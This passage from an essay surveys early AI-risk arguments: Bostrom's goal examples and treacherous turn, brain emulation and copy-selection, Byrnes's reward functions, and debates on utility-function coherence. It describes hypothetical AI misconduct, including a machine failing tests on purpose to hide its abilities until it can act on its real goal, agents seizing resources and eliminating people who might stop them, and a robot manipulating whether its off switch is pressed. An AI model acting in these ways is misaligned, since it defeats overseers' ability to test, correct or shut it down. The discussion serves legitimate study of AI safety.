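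Bostrom also considers giving the machine an instruction to do what its makers mean. He thinks that if anyone could code this in a general and powerful way, it could serve as the whole goal. But someone would first have to define "what I mean." He ends up with something like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

Bostrom calls the examples illustrations, and in them he makes the large assumption that the programmers succeed in installing the goal they chose. For happiness, he notes that defining it for a machine is a hard problem and asks readers to suppose that the programmers have "somehow" solved it. He wants to show that a goal can be disastrous even if it is installed successfully. This is a fair way to argue, but we can learn little from the examples about how he thought real machines would go wrong.

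Other examples don't depend on the machine interpreting its goal strangely. A machine with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computers, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The answer is exactly what they asked for, but the machine does harm in getting it, as step 3 of the risk argument would predict.

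### The source of the goal in the case for doom

Bostrom makes his main argument for catastrophe before he gives any of these examples. The first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to shape the future by itself. Because of orthogonality, nobody can assume it will have humane goals. He writes that it is "technically a lot easier" to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, and concludes that the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic" goal of this kind unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it. Because of convergence, it would have reason to take resources and remove threats.

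Bostrom explains why in the previous chapter. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but very hard to write one that measures human flourishing or justice. Simple goals are also "easier for an AI to learn". He therefore thinks a programmer who wanted the quickest way to get the machine working, and didn't much care what it did, would install a simple goal. The 2012 paper had said that simple goals would be easier to build, but Bostrom added the point about a hurried programmer for the book.

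This supports the critics better than any of the perverse instantiations, because the central argument here relies on someone choosing the goal. It also fits Bostrom's earlier statement, in the abstract of his paper on ethical issues, that it would be "up to the designers of the superintelligence to specify its original motivations".

Bostrom also wrote "random" and mentioned learning, as his defenders can point out, but he doesn't describe how a machine might learn an arbitrary goal. His comparison with pi is mostly about which goals are easy to write, so it may not carry over to training. A system trained on human writing encounters human aims throughout, and it might learn some of them more easily than an exclusive interest in pi. This doesn't show that it would adopt good aims, but Bostrom would need a different argument to show that simple aims are the default.

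Bostrom's warning about a "treacherous turn" depends less on where the goal came from. He imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new machine in a closed environment, where it behaves well. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it is. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it acts on its real goal. Bostrom is replying directly to the suggestion that careful testing would be enough, and his argument applies equally well to a learned goal and one written by programmers.

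Bostrom comes closest to describing a machine whose goals nobody programmed when he answers Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. He accepts that for much useful software, people no longer write the solution themselves but write a test for success and let the program search for something that passes. A powerful enough search might find a harmful solution. The software might also start planning its own search, and so behave like an agent even though nobody had asked for one. Its plan could begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt.

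The software in this story still tries to pass a test that people wrote, so it differs from a mesa-optimizer with its own objective. But Bostrom saw that agents could "emerge spontaneously and haphazardly" from search. He recommended building them on purpose instead, with values kept separate from beliefs, so that there would be "a known place" to inspect the values. In a table of safety measures, he observed that some neural networks are too opaque for people to monitor their plans, and suggested that this might be a reason to avoid them. A readable goal was therefore partly something he recommended, as Yudkowsky had.

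Bostrom also did not expect people to write the machine's knowledge by hand. Early in the book he says that any generally intelligent system would need the ability to learn as part of its core design, and he cites Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. In most of his examples, though, the machine learns about the world after someone has set its goals.

The book therefore scores differently on the six claims depending on which part a reader looks at:

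| Claim | Case for doom and failure examples | Methods for loading values |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Mostly yes, though he allows for "random" goals | Of the full content only in explicit representation and scaffolding; otherwise of a test, a reward, a criterion or nothing |
| Singleness | Usually one simple goal | No, since he wants the goal to capture complex human values |
| Fixity | Yes, the machine protects its goal | Yes in value learning, no in accretion or scaffolding |
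| Explicitness | Usually assumed | Yes where programmers write or replace the goal, no for copied brains |
| Literalism | It satisfies the goal as defined, but can understand what its makers meant | No, and value learning should help to prevent it |
| Coherence | Yes | Mostly, as an ideal that real machines would only approximate |

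## Emulated brains and brain-like machines in risk writing

If engineers scanned someone's brain and ran an accurate emulation of it on a computer, the emulation would have that person's goals without anyone writing them. Several risk writers discussed this possibility between 2008 and 2014, along with machines that borrow methods from the brain without copying a particular person's. The idea that the first very powerful machine would resemble a brain predates all of their work.

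### Good's neural network

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

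He thought the first such machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, and he doubted that a conventional computer could match this even if its parts worked a million times faster. Another reason was that designers who relied on a formal language would have to solve every problem about meaning themselves, whereas a network might learn meanings as a child does, through positive and negative reinforcement. Each artificial synapse would have a few possible strengths. It would have a small chance of moving up a step whenever the machine used it successfully, and a small chance of moving down after a period of disuse.

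Good hedged this prediction. He assumed a neural network partly "for definiteness", and said a machine with very reliable parts might need less parallel working. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had said only that programming might not be enough and that builders might need networks that looked random. He was wrong about the date, since he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century.

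Later risk writers often cited Good for the intelligence explosion, and Good predicted that the machine would be a trained network. They could cite him without sharing that prediction, because the explosion argument works for any machine that can design a better one. People would also still partly shape Good's machine, because it would learn from an instructor who would have to decide what to reinforce.

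### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Good mentioned a more direct approach, which was to simulate every neuron in a brain. At ten dollars per artificial neuron he put the cost at about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would pay it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, worked out what such a project would need, following a workshop in Oxford the year before. It has three stages:

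1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and photograph all of them in fine detail. The workshop's consensus was that they would need to distinguish features of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across.
2. **Model.** Software removes distortions from the images, traces the cells, finds the connections between them and estimates how each part responds to signals. It stores the results in a database.
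3. **Run.** A computer starts from the database and repeatedly applies rules for how each part affects its neighbours. It also simulates a body, and perhaps some surroundings for the body to act in.

Engineers emulating a brain need to know how neurons respond to one another, but not how billions of neurons produce a wish or a belief. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described the method as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". An emulation of a woman who loves her daughter would love her daughter too, even if no one could find the part of the database responsible. Its makers would not have written that motive, so there would be no wording for the emulation to take literally.

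According to the roadmap, brain emulation is feasible only if there is scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which the brain's finer workings don't affect its behaviour except in ways that a simple rule can capture. Most workshop participants expected to find that level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and their internal chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation that behaves like a human being in general from one that behaves like a particular person and keeps most of that person's memories. Only the second would clearly inherit someone's goals.

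Neuromorphic AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain. If researchers on the scanning project discovered how the cortex learns to predict visual input, an engineer could build that mechanism into a new machine before the scan was finished. The machine would learn as people learn but would have no one's memories or attachments. The roadmap lists this kind of engineering among the useful by-products of partial success. It doesn't address whether the by-product would be dangerous, because the workshop had set ethics and social consequences aside.

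### Human values as a starting point

In his 2010 article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers compared the routes to advanced AI and asked how far people could control a machine's values on each. He doubted that direct programming would be the method that succeeded, though he didn't rule it out.

People who programmed a machine directly could control its values by choosing its utility function, if it had one. People who trained or evolved a machine could choose only the starting system, the learning or selection procedure, and which behaviour to reward. Chalmers found evolution especially worrying, because a system that has succeeded by reproducing itself has no particular reason to defer to another species. An emulated or enhanced person would probably keep at least basic human values, but those values can have new consequences in new circumstances.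 For example, emulations that care about their own survival might come to value other emulations above biological people.

His warning applied to all the routes. He expected disaster by human standards if a system much more capable than people ever had the wrong values, even if those values were not hostile. He thought people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a system that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. So at least one prominent version of the risk argument treated a programmer's choice as one possible source of a machine's values, and not the most likely one.

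Chalmers's account also explains why risk writers found emulation attractive. Anna Salamon of MIRI made the case for it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She said that emulations "have our values" and are better understood than other kinds of AI. At that point she showed a slide of soldiers marching to illustrate that human values also have drawbacks. She also co-wrote Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), a short review of human-level AI and its consequences, written partly for newcomers.

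### How a copied mind could become dangerous

Salamon thought a world with emulations would change. She and Shulman gave several reasons to worry about such a world, and none involves a badly written goal.

People could alter the copies. Salamon compared the brain to badly organised software, which is hard to improve one part at a time, but experimenters could try many changes and keep whatever worked. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined experimenters giving thousands or millions of copies of one person different schooling. They would test the copies, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could also change the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. Shulman expected most such changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

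The advantage of emulation is that its makers can build an emulation without understanding how it produces motives, but they can also edit it without knowing how the edit will change those motives. An employer who changes an emulation to help it concentrate might find out much later that it no longer cares about anyone. Salamon warned that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

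Competition could change emulations' values even if nobody wanted that outcome. Shulman argued as follows:

1. Emulations are cheap to copy, so owners make more of them until wages fall to the cost of the computers they run on.
2. At that point, even a small advantage in productivity lets one family of copies outbid the others for computers.
3. Copies that accept deletion have a large advantage. An owner can save a worker at her most alert, make a copy for each short task, delete it when the task is done and start again with a fresh one.
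4. An emulation that cares mainly about its own survival would rather escape than work this way, so it loses its place to one that will sacrifice itself for the group.

Shulman called such a group a superorganism. He thought some people already hold views that would let them join one. They might believe that deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is no worse than waking up without last night's memories, or be willing to die for a cause as long as other copies continue it. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it. Over time, he thought, pressure to adopt risky changes could produce a population that earlier generations would consider "utterly devoid of value". Shulman had also applied the argument about selection to other intelligent software in a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial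 intelligence* (2010).

A superorganism is consistent with instrumental convergence even though its members do not try to stay alive. A machine has a reason to protect itself because its goal is more likely to succeed if something keeps pursuing it. If a thousand copies share the goal, any one of them can accept deletion without putting the goal at risk. The group as a whole would still have a reason to resist destruction.

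Selection can also be deliberate. Shulman described how a government or company could obtain copies with motives it trusted. It would save the state of one emulated person, test copies of her in staged situations, inspect the software as it ran, and then make new copies from the same saved state. Replacing each copy after a short time would prevent its loyalties from changing with experience. Nobody writes a goal in this scheme, but choosing whom to copy could give a ruler much the same control as writing one. Shulman thought such copies could staff an army and a police force, with one officer for every other resident if necessary, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

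The dictatorship requires no change in values, since people have wanted dictatorships before. Copying and speed make them easier to achieve. Salamon pointed out that if the leading project is four years ahead and its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, the emulations have four thousand years of working time before anyone catches up. She offered this as a benefit because they could use the time to make AI safe, but it would be equally useful to a group with worse intentions.

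The danger therefore doesn't require hand-programmed goals, but some of the reasoning changes. Altering copies and competition between them could make a machine's values diverge from what people want, and the standard argument also depends on such a divergence. Speed and copying could let a mind with ordinary human ambitions overpower everyone else. Someone could accept this second argument, which is about concentrated power, and still agree with Pinker that a machine designed by careful engineers would be safe.

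### Bostrom on which technology should come first

If emulations are likely to start with human values, it might seem sensible to speed up brain scanning so that they arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. Bostrom doubted this, although he had helped to write the roadmap. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A very accurate emulation could keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person it came from.
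2. Before the technology became that accurate, it would probably produce a cruder copy. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in 2014, Bostrom called this a "distorted human-ish mind".
3. Before it could produce even that, the research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI".
4. Neuromorphic AI would have some of the brain's mechanisms but wouldn't inherit anyone's values. Eth (2017), in a paper comparing the routes, reports that Bostrom considered it the least safe kind, and explains that it would be messier than AI built from the ground up and so harder to align.
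5. Even if accurate emulations did come first, someone would probably go on to build a different kind of superintelligence. People would then face a second dangerous transition after surviving the first.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both transitions was unclear. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who was pessimistic about people solving the control problem without such help and less worried about neuromorphic AI.

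Some invented numbers show how much depends on the third step. Suppose that ordinary AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, neuromorphic AI a 40% risk, and emulation a 10% risk, followed by a 15% risk when the emulations build something else. The chance of surviving both of the emulation risks is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so the total risk is 23.5%, which is lower than for ordinary AI. But a project that aims at emulation may produce neuromorphic AI instead. If it produces emulation with probability q, its overall risk is 0.235q + 0.4(1 − q), which is below 30% only if q is more than about 61%.

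Nobody knows the value of q. Salamon said she was least certain about the order of arrival. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons, and she noted that progress on any of these would also speed up brain-like AI. She still thought it was at least worth investigating whether to accelerate the research. Bostrom's third step is plausible because a useful mechanism is likely to be easier to extract than a whole person, but it is a guess about the order of future discoveries.

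Steps 3 and 4 matter most for the charge about hand-programmed goals. Bostrom expected a machine that learned in a brain-like way to be more dangerous than one designed from scratch, partly because people would have less control over its values. This ranking would be odd if he had thought the danger came mainly from literal-minded engineers writing bad objectives.

### How central these passages were

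Defenders can cite all of this to show that the risk writers knew a machine's goals might not come from a programmer, but it is weaker evidence that they usually expected this. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, described Shulman's paper as making an "auxiliary argument". The Singularity Institute's main argument, as Hanson summarized it, was that someone would soon design an architecture that lets an artificial mind grow very quickly from stupid to extremely clever.

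Other texts treated emulation as a separate topic. The 2012 chapter that introduced the Golem Genie left out machines based on human brains to save space. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary on LessWrong, covered the values of emulations in one sentence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier guide to Bostrom's book, contrasted copying a brain with "developing intelligent algorithms by hand". That phrase is the guide's own and refers to algorithms, not goals, but it shows how one sympathetic reader pictured the alternative to emulation.

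The contrast helps the critics in another way. The writers liked emulation because it would come with human values, which implies that on most other routes somebody would have to supply those values. Bostrom included inheritance from a human brain among his grounds for predicting a machine's goals, but most of his worked examples concern artificial agents whose goals somebody has specified. Chalmers is the clearest exception, because he also discussed machines that acquire their values through learning and evolution.

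### Byrnes on brain-like AGI

Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's design in 2023, has since argued that a brain-like machine would still depend on something programmers write. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, predicts that a new kind of AI will replace large language models as the route to the most powerful systems. It would use the learning methods that let people invent science and technology from scratch. He doesn't mean emulation, and he says the machine need not have human drives. He expects it to acquire its desires in this way:

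1. Programmers write a reward function in code. In people, he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem do this job by making food pleasant when someone is hungry and injury unpleasant.
2. As the machine acts, it learns to predict which situations and plans lead to reward.
3. It uses those predictions to choose new plans, so they come to work as its desires.

Programmers write the reward function from which the machine's desires develop, not the desires themselves. Byrnes says this revives the old worry about a literal-minded genie, because the function is in a programming language and affects the machine as written, whatever the programmers meant. As in Bensinger's reply to Loosemore, the machine could understand what the programmers wanted and still not pursue it.

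Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone watching can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get it. But the observer has a reason to join the queue only if he already wants ice cream or wants to do what other people do. Byrnes thinks people easily overlook this because most have an innate wish to fit in. A machine without such a drive could learn everything about kindness from watching people and still not become kind. He thinks large language models are different because their training turns predictions of what people write directly into behaviour. He expects this advantage to shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

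Developers could replace the handwritten code with the kind of network they already use to train chatbots, one that has learned from examples which behaviour people approve of. Byrnes replies that this training only mildly adjusts behaviour chatbots have already learned from human text, whereas in a brain-like machine reinforcement would have to build all of the behaviour. A strong search would then find cases the network judges wrongly, which is the problem he saw in LeCun's design. The network also couldn't tell a machine that behaves well from one that behaves badly without getting caught.

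Byrnes thinks a good reward function would instead look like readable code. He guesses that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. This is speculative, and he says nobody yet knows what those lines would be. His forecast about technology is also open to doubt, because the leading systems are still language models. If they remain so, the reward function he describes may never have as large a role as he forecasts.

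Byrnes's account also changes the comparison between AI development and evolution. Natural selection shaped people's innate drives, and those drives then shaped their desires over a lifetime. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects a similar two-step gap between what AI developers select for and what the machine wants. Byrnes expects only one step, because programmers will write the drives themselves, and he thinks this is probably an improvement. Even so, the learned desires can differ from the reward function. The machine judges a new plan by its predictions, and the actual reward corrects those predictions only after the machine has acted, which would be too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

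## Utility functions as descriptions and as designs

Byrnes's reward function is code that programmers write and the machine runs. Many classical texts mention a utility function without saying whether any such code exists. Karnofsky and Loosemore took these passages to describe a component of the machine. Defenders reply that economists also give shoppers utility functions, without claiming that shoppers have tables of numbers in their heads. On their reading, the function only describes how the machine chooses. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it doesn't show that every author used it that way.

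### The representation theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the mathematics in the 1940s as part of their theory of games. Their theorem is about an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
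- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for sure, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

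An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone can assign a number u(x) to each outcome x so that the agent always ranks lotteries by this sum:

EU = p[1]·u(x[1]) + p[2]·u(x[2]) + … + p[n]·u(x[n])

Here x[1] to x[n] are the outcomes in a lottery, p[1] to p[n] are their probabilities, and EU is the lottery's expected utility.

Suppose a cleaning robot prefers a clean floor to a half-clean one, and a half-clean floor to a dirty one. An observer gives the clean floor a score of 1 and the dirty floor a score of 0. She offers the robot gambles and finds that it is indifferent between a half-clean floor for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of a clean floor and a 30% chance of a dirty one. She therefore gives the half-clean floor 0.7. Now she can predict choices she has never seen. An even chance of a clean or a half-clean floor scores 0.85, and an 80% chance of a clean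 floor with a 20% chance of a dirty one scores 0.8, so the robot will prefer the first.

The number 0.7 is in the observer's notebook, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it is also anywhere in the robot. A second observer could double all the numbers, or add a million to each, and make the same predictions. The robot might run on rules that don't involve utility at all. So the theorem connects coherence with the existence of a utility function, but it doesn't show whether the function is explicitly represented in the robot or whether anyone wrote it. Nor does it require the robot to have a single goal, since an outcome can include everything the robot cares about.

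### Paying to go in circles

The theorem doesn't show that a machine will satisfy the axioms. The usual reason to expect this is that a machine that violates them will waste things it values. Suppose an agent starts with A, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap it likes.

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A. The agent prefers C, so it swaps and pays 1.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C, and the agent pays another 1.
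3. The trader offers A in exchange for B, and the agent pays another 1.

The agent has A again and is 3 poorer. After ten rounds it has lost 30, although it considered every swap an improvement. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). Such preferences can be wasteful even when nobody exploits them. Omohundro's traveller, for example, loses time and taxi fares because he keeps moving between three cities.

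This pump works only against circular preferences. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave another for Independence, based on a well-known experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) to be more than 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) to be more than 0.5 × u($1m), so u($1m) must be less than 0.9 × u($5m), and no utility function can fit both preferences.

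Yudkowsky imagines a switch and a coin to show how this could cost someone money. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, he gets a certain $1 million when the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million when it is at B. Before the toss, he is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin then lands tails, he is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so he pays another penny to move it back.

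Yudkowsky says that these examples are only intuitive arguments and that the real theorems are much harder. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson treats the subject more rigorously and claims to find compelling arguments of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. He concludes that rational agents ought to satisfy these axioms, whereas the risk writers wanted to predict that powerful machines will satisfy them.

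### A test for idealizations

An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit well by treating the planet as a single point, because its size hardly affects the orbit. But if she concluded that the planet has no tides, she would be mistaking her simplification for a fact. A similar test applies to utility functions. If an author draws any conclusion that holds only if the function is stored in the machine, the author is using it as part of a design, at least in that passage. Otherwise, the function is an idealization.

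The test is about whether a utility function is explicit. A stored function could still come from training or from the machine itself, so failing the test doesn't show that an author expected programmers to write the goal.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) clearly passes. It proposes measuring a mind's power by counting the possible states of the world that the mind would like at least as much as the one it achieved, then dividing by the total number of possible states. A smaller fraction means a more powerful mind, and one in a million scores about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Yudkowsky refers to a process's "implicit or explicit preference ordering" and wants the measure to cover natural selection, which stores no goals. An observer who doesn't know what a mind wants has to infer it from what the mind does. He also calls expected utility an ideal that one tries to approximate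 with other measures.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also treats utility functions as descriptions. Its main example is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about saving as many lives as he can. If he succeeds, his choices will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life. Otherwise he could save more people by moving money from one purchase to another. But he may never think of a price, and may even find the idea offensive. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000, and it would be pointless to ask which is really in his head. When Yudkowsky applies this to AI, he concludes only that a sufficiently advanced machine would look to people as if it had roughly consistent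 probabilities and utilities.

Yudkowsky's 2016 talk at Stanford, "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", is less consistent. He said that someone who avoids certain self-defeating choices "will be behaving as if you have a utility function", which is the descriptive use again. He then discussed the enchanted broom from the Disney film *Fantasia* as if it were a robot with a utility function of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom floods the workshop. Any machine that ranked outcomes this way would do the same damage, whether or not it stored a utility function.

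But Yudkowsky also wanted a utility function for a robot with an off switch. An obvious attempt rewards the robot for filling the cauldron if nobody presses the switch, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of filling the cauldron and 99.9% sure of being able to shut down. It then has a reason to get someone to press the switch. If the probabilities were swapped, it would have a reason to stop people from pressing it. Yudkowsky presented the search for a better function as an open problem. Solving it would help only people who could put the solution into a machine, so in this part of the talk the function is part of a design.

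### Omohundro's two uses

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) treats utility functions both as descriptions and as designs in its abstract. It says that certain drives will appear in advanced AI systems "of any design" unless counteracted, and that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions".

The drives toward survival and resources pass the test because they don't depend on how a goal is stored. In his later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro builds intuition with a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible. More computing power would help the robot win whether its goal was in one line of code or spread over a billion connections. A reader could still think that someone had typed in the function, because Omohundro states the goal before he says anything else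 about the robot.

The prediction about clarified goals fails the test because it is a claim about what the machine will store. But the machine does the storing itself, as it also does in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*. The prediction is therefore good evidence that he expected goals to be explicit in the long run, but not that he expected programmers to write them.

The theorem alone doesn't support the prediction. It establishes that a utility function describing a consistent agent exists, and Omohundro adds that the agent will find that function and install it. A person can divide her evenings between two games quite consistently without finding or installing such a function. A machine that rewrites its own code has more reason to do so, since it needs some way to check that the new version has the same goals. But a written version of a complicated goal might omit part of it, so a cautious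 machine could leave the original unchanged.

### Machines with unlimited computing power

MIRI spent years on a programme it called agent foundations, which studied ideal agents that nobody could build. One was AIXI, a mathematical agent invented by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI would need infinite computing power, because it considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

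In the 2016 talk, Yudkowsky defended this approach by arguing that anyone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand what the problem is. His example was chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950, Claude Shannon described in passing how a computer with unlimited power could play it perfectly by searching every possible continuation. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with limited computing power.

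This is a good defence against the complaint that real machines don't have AIXI's infinite computing power, which everyone knew was a simplification. It applies less well to the explicit goal. Part of the programme was research into how a machine could build a more capable successor and prove that the successor would have the same goal. Such a proof needs a precise statement of the goal and a program to compare it with, so these results would be of little use for a machine whose goal nobody could locate. MIRI may have hoped to relax the assumption of an explicit goal later, but that assumption was also close to what the institute had been recommending since *Creating Friendly AI*.

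| Text | Conclusion that needs no stored function | Conclusion that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimization*, 2008 | How to measure a mind's power from its results | None |
| Omohundro's papers on drives, 2008 and 2013 | Capable machines will seek resources and avoid shutdown | Self-improving machines will write out their goals |
| Yudkowsky's talk, 2016 | Consistent choosers act as if they had a utility function | A well-chosen function could make an off switch work |
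| *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, 2017 | Advanced machines will look consistent to people | None |
| Agent foundations | What an ideal reasoner would do | A machine can prove that its successor shares its goal |

### A utility function for anything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that the descriptive reading proves too little, because some utility function describes any behaviour whatsoever. He shows how to construct it. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the action the agent takes next. Then define:

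- U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h
- U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does. Any other behavior would score less, so the agent maximizes U.

A toy dog nods when someone pats it and otherwise stays still. Its utility function gives it 1 for each nod after a pat and 1 for each moment of stillness the rest of the time. If a child takes out the battery, the toy stops nodding, but the function also gives 1 for staying still without a battery, so protecting the battery would not raise the toy's score. The toy maximizes a utility function and has none of the drives that Omohundro described.

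The construction can also describe the victim of the money pump as maximizing utility. If outcomes include the whole history, an agent that keeps swapping A, C and B may prefer histories with a lot of swapping and be willing to pay for them. Yudkowsky noted this possibility in 2008, when he wrote that going round in circles is stupid "unless the interim states of churning have high terminal utility". In 2017 he considered someone who excuses the inconsistent choices about millions of dollars by saying that they value the feeling of certainty. He accepted that a person may value such a feeling, but doubted that a minute of it was worth giving up the chance of $5 million.

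Shah distinguished two reasons for expecting machines to pursue goals. One is that intelligence alone implies it, and the other is that people are likely to build such machines. He objected only to the first.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct, although its author later lost confidence in its definitions. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her title makes a weaker claim than the view he attacked, since a force toward goal-directed behaviour can exist without always producing it.

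Shah is right about the logic. Consistent choices lead to resource-seeking only if we also assume that the machine cares about outcomes, such as how many paperclips exist next year, and not only about its own next movement. There are good reasons to expect this of many machines. People build them to get results, and a training procedure that scores results also penalizes going in circles, so it tends to remove any preference for doing so. But these reasons come from how people build and train machines, and they don't follow from any theorem about consistency.

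The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar observation ten years earlier in a comment on *Optimization*, writing that "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He added that this didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky's post suggests why. Calling something an optimizer is useful only if the description makes its behaviour easier to predict. Someone who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win can predict the result of a game but not the machine's moves. Shah's function for the toy dog predicts nothing until somebody has listed everything the toy does, and that list makes the function unnecessary.

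Defenders can therefore say that a utility function only describes a machine's behavior, but the risk argument needs more than the fact that such a description always exists. The description has to be about outcomes and short enough to predict what the machine will do in new situations. That is a substantial claim about the machine, even if nobody stored the function in it.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

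Shah objected that a utility function is too easy to find. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that some capable agents might not have one. The objections are compatible because they concern different functions. Shah's function covers entire histories, including the agent's own actions, while Thornley asks whether an agent's preferences between lotteries fit the axioms.

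Writers on AI risk had often cited theorems to show that any agent without a utility function will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Some of the others restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considered the real argument, does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which, he says, Omohundro overlooked completeness.

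Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can violate completeness even if it always picks something when it has to choose, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will pick whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not settle the choice. In that case she has a gap in her preferences, because she doesn't regard the two as equally good.

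A gap seems to make her easy to exploit. She starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she prefers neither side of the trade. Then he offers her the egg back for the album, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what she started with.

Thornley points out that she doesn't have to make the second trade. She can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule will never make an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict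 what it would do at each stage.

Some replies were about the word "theorem". One commenter proved a small result, that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences, and offered it as a coherence theorem. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem but noted that ruling out circular preferences is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility.

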